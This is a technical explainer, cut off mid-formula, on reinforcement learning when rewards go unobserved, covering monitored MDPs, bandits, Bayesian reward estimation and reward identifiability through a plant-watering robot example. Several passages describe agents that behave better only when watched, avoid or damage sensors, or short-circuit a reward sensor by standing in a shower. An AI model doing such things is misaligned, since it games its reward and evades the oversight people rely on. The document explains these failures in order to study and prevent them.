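# Reinforcement learning when the reward is rarely or never observed

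## States, rewards and what the agent is allowed to see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, called the reward, which is higher the better things have gone. Over many rounds, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Researchers have applied the method to Go, poker, steering stratospheric balloons and cooling data centres. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) point out in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* that the agent receives an immediate reward for each action in all of these applications.

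In many tasks, the agent does not always see its reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling give the example of a household robot that waters plants. It learns from residents, who praise it when they see it water a thirsty plant, and perhaps from moisture sensors in some of the pots. But people go out, and a sensor for every pot may cost more than it is worth. The robot's score still depends on all the plants, including those it waters when nobody is home. Learning to do well when the reward is rarely or never seen is a problem with its own theory and algorithms, which build on the standard model of reinforcement learning.

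### The Markov decision process

That model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling's simulation of the watering robot illustrates most of them.

The *states* are the situations that can arise. The simulated room is a grid of 10 by 10 cells with eight plants, each fully dry, partly dry or wet, so a state records where the robot is, where the plants are and how dry each one is. The *actions* are what the agent can do, which here means moving one cell in any of four directions, watering, or staying put. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. Watering a dry plant makes it one level wetter, but at each step there is also a 5% chance that a random plant dries by one level. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action. The robot gets +1 for watering a plant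 that is fully or partly dry, −1 for watering one that is already wet, and −0.2 for pouring water on the floor. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that a state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook. If the robot's state left out how dry the soil is, it would fail this condition, because the future would also depend on which pots the robot had already watered.

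A *policy* is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later ones discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

If γ = 0.9 and a robot is standing at a fully dry fern, two pours earn 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A third pour lands on wet soil and subtracts 0.81, lowering the return to 1.09. If the fern is three steps away, the robot earns nothing on the way, and the first pour is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, from its current position. With γ = 0, that pour would be worth nothing, and walking to the fern would have no higher value than staying put. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return, and it usually starts without knowing either the transition function or the reward function.

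Many algorithms do this by estimating the value of each action, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the best policy from then on. These values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [average over next states s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′)]

A reward therefore affects the value of the state where it occurs and, through the second term, the value of every state that leads there. If the reward is unknown, those values are unknown too. For example, if the robot doesn't know the reward for watering the fern, it also doesn't know the value of crossing the room towards it.

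### Bandits and regret

When the agent's choices don't affect what situation comes next, the problem reduces to a multi-armed bandit, which *Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-making in Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2022) describes as an MDP with a single state. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but have different payouts. In the basic version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the agent picks one of K arms in each of T rounds and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, and each pull draws from it independently.

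Suppose the robot is comparing two plant foods, using one a day on a supply of identical seedlings, for 100 days. The better food has a mean reward of 0.8 and the other of 0.5. Researchers measure the robot's performance by its *regret*, the gap between what the best arm would have earned on average and what the chosen arms earn on average:

regret = μ* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ(a) is the mean reward of arm a, and μ* is the highest of these means. If the robot tries each food for ten days and then settles on the better one, it has had ten bad days with a regret of 0.3 each, for a total of 3. If an unlucky trial leads it to settle on the worse food, it has 90 bad days and a regret of 27. Slivkins proves that, with a trial period of suitable length, the expected regret of this simple plan grows roughly as T to the power 2/3, so the average regret per day shrinks towards zero.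 The proof uses the fact that the mean of N independent observations approaches the true mean at a rate of about 1/√N. It requires the observations to arrive and their errors to be independent.

The same measure extends to MDPs, where regret is how much less reward an agent earns than the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent saw, so two robots that make the same choices accumulate regret at the same rate, even if one has a broken sensor.

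Even in an ordinary bandit problem, the agent observes a reward only for the arm it chose. Sometimes the structure of the problem lets it infer what other arms would have returned. In Slivkins's example, a shop sets prices. A sale at one price shows that the customer would also have bought at any lower price, and a refusal shows that the customer would not have bought at any higher one.

### The reward as a score and as a signal

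In the textbook account, the reward both defines success and provides the feedback from which the agent learns. Sutton and Barto's chapter combines these roles in its reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The word "received" assumes that the agent observes the reward. Yet the same chapter places the calculation of the reward outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. A reward calculated outside the agent can still exist when the agent does not observe it.

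Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, formally separate the *true reward*, which determines the agent's score, from the *observed reward*, which the agent receives as evidence about the true reward. When the agent receives no number, the observed reward is the special value ⊥, but the true reward still counts. The agent aims to maximize the discounted sum of true rewards but can learn only from the observed ones. A separate process, the *monitor*, determines what the agent sees and has no influence on the true reward for the task. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a human supervisor who leaves the room. The task stays the same because the supervisor, if present, would still give the same rewards.

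An algorithm cannot add ⊥ to a sum, but replacing it with zero can teach the watering robot the wrong behaviour. Watering a wet fern earns −1 when the owner is watching but is recorded as 0 when the house is empty, so the robot can learn to avoid penalties by keeping out of sight. Watering a dry fern unseen is also recorded as 0, which gives the robot little reason to do it. Parisi and colleagues warn that an agent should not take a lack of reward to mean that all behaviour is equally good, nor treat avoiding or damaging the sensors as a way to escape penalties.

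### Where rewards go unseen

Kazemipour and colleagues list several ordinary causes of missing rewards. Human supervisors have limited time and may never be available in the evening. Sensors break or cover only part of the space where the agent works. Rewards can also disappear when an agent moves from training to deployment. A simulator can calculate the exact reward at every step, but a customer's living room has nothing comparable, and the agent may meet states there that never came up in training.

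Rewards may also go unobserved because measuring them is expensive. A laboratory has to make and test a new compound to learn how well it works, and each test uses material and staff time, so the laboratory tests some candidates and guesses at the rest. The agent can still find out a missing reward here by paying for the test. Similarly, the watering robot can wait until the owner comes home before it tries something new. But it cannot learn the reward for a pot that has no sensor and that nobody ever looks at.

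### Situations that resemble a missing reward

Several well-studied problems resemble a missing reward but need different solutions. The table illustrates each one with the watering robot.

| Situation | What counts towards the score | What the robot receives |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | +1 when all eight plants are wet, 0 at every other step | The correct number each time, almost always 0 |
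| Delayed reward | The health of the fern on Friday, which depends on Monday's watering | The correct number, on Friday |
| Hidden state, visible reward | +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for a wet one | The correct number after each pour, but no reading of the soil beforehand |
| Unbiased noisy reward | +1 for watering a dry plant | 0.7 on one visit, 1.4 on another, and 1 on average |
| Systematically wrong reward | −1 for watering a wet plant | +1 every time, because the sensor in that pot is stuck on "dry" |
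| Missing reward | −1 for watering a wet plant | ⊥, because nobody is home and the pot has no sensor |

An agent with sparse rewards still sees every reward. A robot that receives 0 for crossing the carpet learns that crossing it earns nothing, but if it receives ⊥, the reward could have been anything. A common remedy for sparse rewards is for the agent to give itself a bonus, for instance for reaching rarely visited states, so that it keeps exploring until it finds the real reward. Parisi and colleagues expect such bonuses to remain useful when rewards are missing, but only for exploration. The robot can't learn from a novelty bonus whether the fern needed water.

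Parisi and colleagues argue against treating a missing reward as a delayed one. Suppose a robot spills water at noon, and its owner comes home at six, finds a wet floor and scolds it. The state would have to include a record of the spill all afternoon, and the robot would have to work out which of hundreds of actions led to the scolding. Worse, the late reward may never come, because the floor may dry before six or the robot may spill only where the owner will not notice. The behaviour is still undesirable in those cases.

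Hidden states are a separate problem from missing rewards and have their own literature. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, as an MDP whose underlying state the agent cannot use directly to choose its actions. For example, a robot without a moisture probe must infer the plant's state from drooping leaves, but it still receives the correct reward for every pour. When the reward is missing, the robot may have a perfect view of the plant and the soil and be able to explore the whole room, but it has no way to judge what it did. The two problems can occur together. In Mohammedalamen and Bowling's simulation, the robot sees only an 11-by-11 window of cells centred on itself, so it cannot see the far side of the room from a corner, and some of the rewards in their experiments are also missing.

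Noise and systematic error look the same on a single visit. Averaging over many visits removes noise that is drawn afresh each time, but not an error that is fixed for a given state. Researchers call this fixed error corrupted reward. In one respect it is worse than a missing reward, because ⊥ shows that a reward is missing, while a false +1 looks the same as a true one. Engineers sometimes introduce such errors themselves, for example through the common practice of clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which Parisi and colleagues mention. Clipping turns a penalty of −10 into −1, and in a small example of theirs it makes a bad route look as good as the best one.

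### What kind of uncertainty is a missing reward?

Machine learning researchers distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but they can look up the word in a dictionary, while the toss stays uncertain until the coin lands. For the watering robot, uncertainty about which plant will dry out next is aleatoric, and uncertainty about whether a cactus should get any water is epistemic.

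Whether uncertainty looks like chance or missing information depends on what the agent can measure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data points that overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Similarly, a moisture probe would help explain why a watering robot's scores seem to vary at random from one pour to the next. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also concede that the source of uncertainty may not matter when an agent must decide at once. It does matter if the agent can postpone the decision or gather more information, as the watering robot can when it saves its experiments for when its owner is home.

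Parisi and colleagues class the missing reward as epistemic uncertainty, which seems right, though it fits the category awkwardly. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce. But more data of the same sort doesn't help with the pot in the corner, because the robot gets ⊥ however many times it waters that pot. Only evidence from another source could reduce the uncertainty.

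The most obvious place to look is in similar states. Most practical agents already use these, because they have too many states to give each one its own entry in a table. Even the toy room has more than 10²¹. *Function approximation* replaces the table with a formula, usually a neural network, that computes a reward or a value from the features of a state and has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. Adjusting those parameters after one observation also changes the predictions for similar states. A pour on a dry fern in front of the owner therefore changes the predicted reward for a dry fern in an empty house, whether or not the two should get the same score.

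## Why repeated visits can fail, and how similar states can replace them

An agent can improve its estimate of a reward by revisiting the same state or by visiting similar ones. Which of these works depends on how the errors in the observed reward arise.

### Averaging over visits

In a stochastic bandit, where each pull of an arm is an independent draw, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average reward is likely to fall from the true mean. For n rewards between 0 and 1, with observed average m and true mean μ:

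P(|m − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

If we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε, we get √(ln 40 / 2n), a margin of error that holds with at least 95% probability. The margin shrinks as 1/√n. With 10 pulls it is 0.43, which is nearly useless on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 pulls it is 0.043, and reaching 0.0043 takes 100,000 pulls. The inequality holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

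Averaging can also cope with some biased noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) considers rewards that take one of two values and flip at random, at the same rates in every state. Suppose the values are 1 and 0, and a 1 turns into a 0 on 20% of visits while a 0 turns into a 1 on 10%. The average reading then approaches 0.8 in a good state and 0.1 in a bad one. Both averages are wrong, but the good state's is still higher, and an agent that knows the two rates can recover the true rewards.

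### Errors that repeat

Now suppose that chance acts only once in each state:

y(s) = R(s) + b(s)

Here y(s) is the observed reward, R(s) is the true reward and b(s) is the fixed error. Let b(s) have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 across states. The typical error is 1 after one visit to a state and still 1 after 100 visits, because the watering robot observes the same number each time. If the robot treated these observations as independent, it would calculate a smaller margin of error with each visit, but around R(s) + b(s) instead of R(s).

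Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot can stay there all day without receiving any sign that something is wrong. Less dramatic errors can also mislead an agent. Among 100 states with equal true rewards and independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the highest reading exceeds the true reward by about 2.5 on average. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward therefore tends to pick a state with a large positive error, and a second reading will repeat the error and seem to confirm the choice.

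Statisticians and computer scientists encountered this problem long before it came up in reinforcement learning. *Group-based Query Learning for rapid diagnosis in time-critical situations* (2009) calls it persistent noise. The task is to identify an unknown object from yes-or-no questions, some of which get the wrong answer every time they are asked. Repeating a question doesn't help, so the method groups all the patterns of answers that one object could produce with a few errors, and searches for the right group. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm has to know in advance which questions are prone to error.

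Language models make persistent errors too. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) examines vision-language models that read the elements of an agent's surroundings from images. When a model with 4 billion parameters misread the same piece of text in two episodes, it produced the same wrong text in 98.9% of cases, against 45.6% if the errors had been independent. Misreadings also kept recurring on the same elements when the model sampled its output at random, so deterministic output doesn't fully explain the repetition. Predicting the next error from the error rates of similar elements gave a score of 0.827, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding each element's own history raised the score to 0.981, but an agent can only build this history if it has correct readings to compare with.

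*Not One Belief* (2026) follows 81 trivia questions that the model Qwen2.5-7B had already answered wrongly twice. Asking again corrected three of the answers by the tenth turn, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer in the conversation corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. The questions were selected for repeated errors, so these figures don't apply to wrong answers in general. But if a model like this were grading another agent's work, a hundred grades for the same answer could provide little more information than one.

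When repeating a measurement can only give the same result, an agent should measure something else, but some agents don't. In a test from *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), three language models chose which candidates to measure next in an optimisation task whose history already included two measurements of the best candidate. Even when the readings were exact, the models used between about a quarter and over half of the round for re-testing. They re-tested much more when the readings were noisy. If the error is fixed for each state, the reading may be far from the truth, but measuring the state again still adds nothing, so an agent should act as it would with exact readings.

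### Averaging over states

Suppose the robot waters 100 dry ferns, each in its own pot with its own sensor, and the true reward for watering a dry fern is θ in every pot. Each reading is θ plus that sensor's fixed error. If the errors are independent with standard deviation 1, the average of the 100 readings has a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1. Each sensor is as inaccurate as before, but the errors differ from pot to pot and largely cancel out in the average. The robot can also estimate each sensor's error, since a sensor that reads 2.3 above the average probably has an error of about 2.3.

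In practice, a sensor may have a fixed error and also fluctuate from visit to visit. If the robot visits m pots n times each, the variance of its estimate of θ is

σ_b²/m + σ_v²/(mn)

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the fixed error and σ_v that of the noise drawn per visit. Repeat visits reduce only the second term. With both standard deviations equal to 1, a budget of 100 visits gives these results:

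| Pots visited | Visits to each | Variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

### States that are only partly alike

Most states share some properties and differ in others. A linear reward model describes each state by a list of features φ(s), such as whether the soil is dry and whether the plant is a cactus, and gives each feature a weight:

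R(s) = φ(s)·θ = φ₁(s)θ₁ + φ₂(s)θ₂ + … + φ_d(s)θ_d

The agent doesn't know the weights θ. Before seeing any rewards, it treats them as Gaussian with a mean of zero and a covariance matrix Σ₀, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the weights are related. Each observed state i then provides yᵢ = φᵢ·θ + bᵢ, where the errors bᵢ are independent and Gaussian with variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability of the readings given that θ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which, apart from a constant, is

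−½ θᵀΣ₀⁻¹θ − (1/2σ²) ∑ᵢ (yᵢ − φᵢ·θ)²

This expression is quadratic in θ, so the posterior distribution is also Gaussian. Collecting the terms in which θ appears twice gives its covariance, and the terms in which θ appears once then give its mean:

Σₙ = (Σ₀⁻¹ + σ⁻² ∑ᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹

θ̂ = σ⁻² Σₙ ∑ᵢ φᵢyᵢ

For a new state with features φ′, the predicted reward is φ′·θ̂ and its variance is φ′ᵀΣₙφ′. Rasmussen and Williams derive these formulas in the chapter *Regression* of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006). The formulas assume independent errors, so when a state's error is the same on every visit, the sums must include each state only once. Counting one pot 100 times would shrink the calculated variance without improving the estimate.

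If "dry soil" is the only feature, all 100 ferns have it, and Σ₀ and σ² are both 1, the posterior variance is 1/(1 + 100), or 0.0099. This is almost exactly the result of simple averaging. Now add a second feature, "cactus", whose weight also has a prior variance of 1 and is independent of the first. Every dry fern has φ = (1, 0), so

Σₙ⁻¹ = [1 + 100, 0; 0, 1] and Σₙ = [0.0099, 0; 0, 1]

The variance for a dry fern is 0.0099. For a dry cactus, with φ′ = (1, 1), it is 1.0099, nearly all of which comes from the cactus feature. For a wet cactus, with φ′ = (0, 1), it is 1, the same as before the robot saw anything, and seeing a million more ferns would not change it. Without observing a cactus, the robot can reduce this variance only if the prior links the two weights. If the robot's designers have reason to think the weights are related, they can encode this in the off-diagonal entries of Σ₀,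 and the ferns will then provide some evidence about cacti.

The same matrix appears in linear bandits, where the mean reward of each arm is a weighted sum of its features. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) estimates the weights by least squares with a penalty λ on their size, and calls V = λI + ∑ xxᵀ the information matrix, where x is an arm's features. If Σ₀ is (σ²/λ)I, then σ²V⁻¹ is the posterior covariance above. *Spectral bandits* (2026) replaces λI with a more general matrix, which corresponds to Σ₀⁻¹. An algorithm in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2008) first plays a set of arms with linearly independent features, then repeatedly chooses the arm with the highest plausible reward given the uncertainty in the weights. Because the arms share these weights, pulling one arm narrows the range of plausible rewards for every arm with related features.

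*On the Complexity of Representation Learning in Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) proves that when the features describe the rewards correctly, any good algorithm must explore all feature directions, because data that miss a direction contain no information about arms that differ in it. A bandit algorithm can meet this requirement by pulling more arms, but the watering robot cannot if it never observes the reward for any cactus.

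### Similarity without a list of features

It is often easier to say how alike two states are than to list the features that matter. In the linear model, the prior covariance between the rewards of states s and s′ is k(s, s′) = φ(s)ᵀΣ₀φ(s′), and Rasmussen and Williams show that the features enter the predictions only through this quantity. The predictive variance for a new state s′ becomes

k(s′, s′) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

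where K contains the covariances between the observed states, and the vector k contains those between the observed states and s′. A designer can then choose the function k directly, without writing down any features. The result is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. If k is zero between s′ and every observed state, the second term vanishes and the prior variance remains.

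A common choice is k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two states. After one exact reading, the variance at distance d falls from 1 to 1 − exp(−d²). That is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Choosing the units for d therefore means assuming how far away a reading is still informative.

Researchers have used Gaussian processes to learn rewards that the agent never receives as numbers. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) learns a robot's reward function from people's choices between two demonstrated movements. It uses a Gaussian process because the linear combinations of hand-coded features in most earlier work of this type were not expressive enough. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Levine, Koltun and Popović, infers the reward from an expert's demonstrations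 (inverse reinforcement learning) and also learns how relevant each feature is to the similarity between states.

Knowledge about similarity can also be built into a prior over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir do this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for adventure games, where a state records facts such as whether the player has a key and whether a door is locked. Their prior links the rewards of states whose facts are nearly the same, since whether the door is locked makes no difference once the player has the treasure.

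### When the errors are related

The improvement from 1 to 0.1 depends on the errors being independent from one state to the next. Suppose instead that each pair of errors has a correlation ρ. The average of m errors with variance 1 then has the variance

(1/m²)[m + m(m − 1)ρ] = ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

With ρ = 0.2 and 100 states, the variance is 0.208, compared with 0.01 for independent states, and the typical error is 0.46. A hundred pots therefore provide about as much evidence as five independent ones. Adding more states barely helps, because the variance never falls below 0.2.

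Such a correlation can arise when every reading contains a common error with variance 0.2 and an individual error with variance 0.8. All the sensors may come from one badly calibrated batch, or the same owner, who prefers wet soil, may judge every plant. Averaging removes the individual errors but leaves the common one. A robot that wrongly assumed independence would report a 95% margin of about ±0.2, but the true value would lie inside it only about a third of the time.

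If the designers know the correlations, they can replace σ²I in the formulas with the full covariance matrix of the errors, which makes the margins accurate, though wider. Using more varied sources helps more. If the 100 sensors came from five unrelated batches of 20, with a correlation of 0.2 only within each batch, the variance would be 0.2/5 + 0.8/100 = 0.048, less than a quarter of what it was. The readings alone can't correct an error that is the same in all of them, such as when an owner scores every pour half a point too high.

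Real errors may not be Gaussian either. Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption that the observed reward is always within some small distance of the true one, because all of their examples violate it. If a single pot's reading were 100 points too high, the average of 100 pots would rise by one point.

### When the features are wrong

For a given prior and σ², Σₙ depends only on which states the agent has observed, not on the rewards it observed there. Surprising rewards therefore change the estimate without widening the margin.

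Suppose the robot's designers included only one feature, "dry soil", and that watering a dry fern earns +1 while watering a dry cactus earns −1. After watering 100 dry ferns, the robot predicts about +1 for the cactus, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The prediction is off by about 2, or 20 standard deviations. With a separate cactus feature, the prediction would have been the same, but the standard deviation would have been 1, reflecting the robot's lack of experience with cacti. Neural networks can make the same mistake with the features they learn.

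*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) studies rewards that are only approximately linear in the arms' features. Each reading is the sum of a linear function of the arm's features, a fixed deviation for that arm and noise drawn at each pull. If the deviations are zero, the best algorithms that use the d features have a regret of about d√T after T pulls, compared with about √(NT) for algorithms that learn about each of the N arms separately. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the features are therefore worth using only if N is larger than d².

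However, Ghosh and colleagues prove that any algorithm with this low regret on every linear problem must fail on some problem where a single arm deviates from the linear model. In a linear problem with about √T arms, say 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm can keep its regret low only if it pulls inferior arms no more than about √T times in total, so it must pull some inferior arm only a handful of times. If that arm's reward were raised until it was the best, the algorithm would probably behave as before, because it hardly ever tries that arm. It would then miss the best arm in most rounds, and its regret would grow in proportion to T.

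Small but widespread deviations also do damage. Suppose a linear model with d features is within ε of the true reward for every action. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) proves that no algorithm can guarantee an action within the order of ε of the best without examining nearly all the actions, although an algorithm can get within the order of ε√d. According to *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023), the number of queries needed grows exponentially with d for the stricter target but only polynomially for the looser one. With 100 features and ε = 0.05, the looser guarantee is of the order of 0.5, ten times the error in the model.

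Ghosh and colleagues propose a partial remedy, an algorithm that first samples d + 1 arms and tests whether their rewards fit a linear model. If they don't, it ignores the features and learns about each arm from repeated pulls. This works when most arms deviate, since a test on a few arms would usually miss a lone exception. It also requires the deviation to be part of the true reward, so that repeated pulls reveal it. In a bandit whose sensors have fixed errors, the equation looks the same, but the agent should ignore the deviation. If one fern gives an odd reading, either the fern or its sensor may be unusual, and more readings from that pot can't show which.

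### Acting on the average reward function

Suppose the robot is still uncertain about the reward function and will get no more evidence about it. To maximize its expected return, it can replace the possible reward functions with their mean, R̄(s, a) = E[R(s, a)], and solve the resulting MDP as if R̄ were the true reward.

To prove this, fix a policy and let w(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the policy is expected to take action a in state s. A single pour after three steps, for instance, counts as γ³. The return is then a weighted sum of rewards, ∑ w(s, a)R(s, a). The agent may be uncertain about both the transitions, which affect w, and the rewards. Taking the expectation over both gives

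E[∑ w(s, a)R(s, a)] = ∑ E[w(s, a)] E[R(s, a)] = ∑ E[w(s, a)] R̄(s, a)

The first equality requires w and R to be independent. They are independent if the agent's beliefs about transitions and rewards are independent and it receives no further evidence about the reward, because its actions then cannot depend on the true reward. They can still depend on what it learns about the transitions. The last expression is the expected return when the reward function is R̄. Since the equality holds for every policy, the policy that is best for R̄ has the highest expected return under the original uncertainty.

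Ramachandran and Amir prove the result for a known transition function. They also note that the best achievable return for each possible reward function does not depend on what the agent does, so the same policy minimises expected regret. They extend the theorem to other ways of combining the losses from different starting states, such as taking the largest, but their proof doesn't establish this, because the expected largest loss depends on which losses occur together and not only on their averages.

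The action with the highest mean reward can differ from the best action under the most probable reward function. Suppose watering a cactus earns +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Watering is probably a good idea, but its mean reward is −0.2, so the robot should leave the cactus alone. The action with the highest mean may not even be the best under any possible reward function. If action A earns 1 and B earns 0, or the other way round with equal probability, each has a mean of 0.5, so a third action that always earns 0.7 has the highest mean.

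*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an objection by Choi and Kim that rests on this property. An agent that infers rewards from an expert's behaviour and then uses the posterior mean may act inconsistently with the expert, who would never pick the compromise. The objection matters if the aim is to explain or imitate the expert. It doesn't affect the proof, which concerns expected return under the agent's own beliefs, though it may be a reason to check those beliefs.

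In the linear-Gaussian model, the mean reward is φ(s)·θ̂, so the agent can choose its policy without using the predictive variances. The assumptions about error still matter because they affect θ̂. If the prior variance is 1, a single reading of 3 gives an estimate of 1.5 when the error variance is also 1, but only 0.3 when it is 9.

### When the average is not enough

The proof fails if the agent can still learn about the reward. In the cactus example, suppose the owner is at home and will react to the first pour. That pour has an expected reward of −0.2. The robot can then continue if the reaction is good and stop if it is bad, so each later opportunity has an expected reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Over ten opportunities without discounting, trying the first pour has an expected total of −0.2 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.2, while the policy that is best for the mean reward earns nothing.

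AIhub's *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (2021) describes a game in which an agent guesses the label of an image and, after each wrong answer, receives a penalty and guesses again for the same image. A sensible agent treats the penalty as evidence and tries another label, but an agent that acted only on its initial average would repeat its most likely guess forever.

The value of evidence depends on whether it could change what the agent does. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose mazes in which an expert's behaviour will reveal the most about an unknown reward. They select the maze where the best policy under current beliefs has the highest expected regret, and prove that if this regret is zero in every available maze, the mean reward function leads to optimal behaviour in all of them. The agent may then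 still be very uncertain about some rewards, but only those that don't affect optimal behaviour, such as rewards in squares that no optimal policy would visit.

Beliefs about transitions and rewards can also be linked. For example, a greenhouse owner may either water the plants and lock the door or do neither, each with probability one half. A pour inside earns +1 if the plants are dry and −1 if they are wet. The robot can get in only when the plants are dry, so its expected reward for going there to make one pour is 0.5, ignoring discounting. Averaging the reward of a pour separately from the chance of getting in would give an expected reward of zero.

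Finally, an agent may care about more than its expected return. Suppose watering the fern earns 0.9 for certain, while watering an orchid has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. The orchid has the higher mean, but an owner who would be upset to lose it may prefer the fern. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws a set of likely reward functions from the posterior. An agent can use this set to calculate the mean, and a cautious agent can give extra weight to the reward functions in which watering the orchid earns a very low reward.

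## When no amount of experience can settle the reward

An agent that acts on its average reward function does as well as its knowledge allows, but it may still earn much less than an agent that knows the true reward function. In some environments it can never close this gap, because it would observe exactly the same things under two different reward functions.

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives a minimal example. The agent starts in a state with a true reward of ½ and has two actions, a₊ and a₋. The two other states have true rewards of 1 and 0. Under the first hypothesis, a₊ always leads to the state with reward 1 and a₋ to the state with reward 0. Under the second, the actions are swapped. The agent receives the same observation whatever it does, so it can never learn which hypothesis is true. Always taking a₊ is the best policy under one hypothesis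 and the worst under the other. A watering robot would have the same problem if it had two unlabelled valves, one for water and one for weedkiller, that both fed a plant neither it nor anyone else ever saw.

If the hypotheses are equally likely, every policy has an expected reward of ½ per step, for a discounted total of 5 when γ = 0.9. An agent that knew the right hypothesis would earn ½ at first and 1 at every later step, for a total of 9.5. The agent could move to the good state at any time if it knew how, so the difference doesn't come from an irreversible mistake.

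Kosoy points out that averaging can hide this loss. In the example, the average reward is ½ everywhere. If this average replaced the true reward, an informed agent could do no better than an ignorant one, and the calculated regret would be zero.

Kosoy's two hypotheses share a reward function and differ in their transitions, but this depends on how we label the states. If we name each state after the action that led to it, the transitions become identical and the rewards become opposites. The two are then *indistinguishable reward functions*, meaning that the agent would get exactly the same observations whichever one were true. A pot whose reward the monitor never shows can create the same problem in the monitored MDPs of Parisi and colleagues.

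A result can go unseen without being undetectable. A donor to a malaria charity may never see whom the money helped, but someone could find out. Kosoy therefore proposes defining rewards by their observable consequences, so that some experiment, perhaps a costly one, can always estimate them.

### Which ambiguities matter

An agent can often do its job without knowing the exact reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the ambiguity that the data leave about the reward with the ambiguity that a task can tolerate. Let f(R) be everything the agent would observe, given unlimited data, if R were the true reward. Let g(R) be what the agent's designers want to compute from R, such as the set of optimal policies. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable if f(R₁) = f(R₂),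 and the ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) for every indistinguishable pair.

Positive scaling is harmless in this sense. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return and leaves the best policy where it was. A less obvious case is *potential shaping*, which gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by the discounted difference:

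R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an endless run, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. The first part of each term cancels the second part of the next, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). Every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by this same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

For example, let the potential be 1 beside the fern and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Stepping up to the fern then adds 0.9 to the reward. Stepping away on the next step subtracts 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so going back and forth gains nothing. If the designers had added only the bonus for arriving, the robot might have kept going back and forth instead of watering. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) traces several well-known faults of this kind to bonuses that don't come from a potential. It also proves that any change other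 than potential shaping and positive scaling can alter the optimal policy in some MDP.

Many more changes are harmless if the environment is fixed. Skalse and colleagues show that R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

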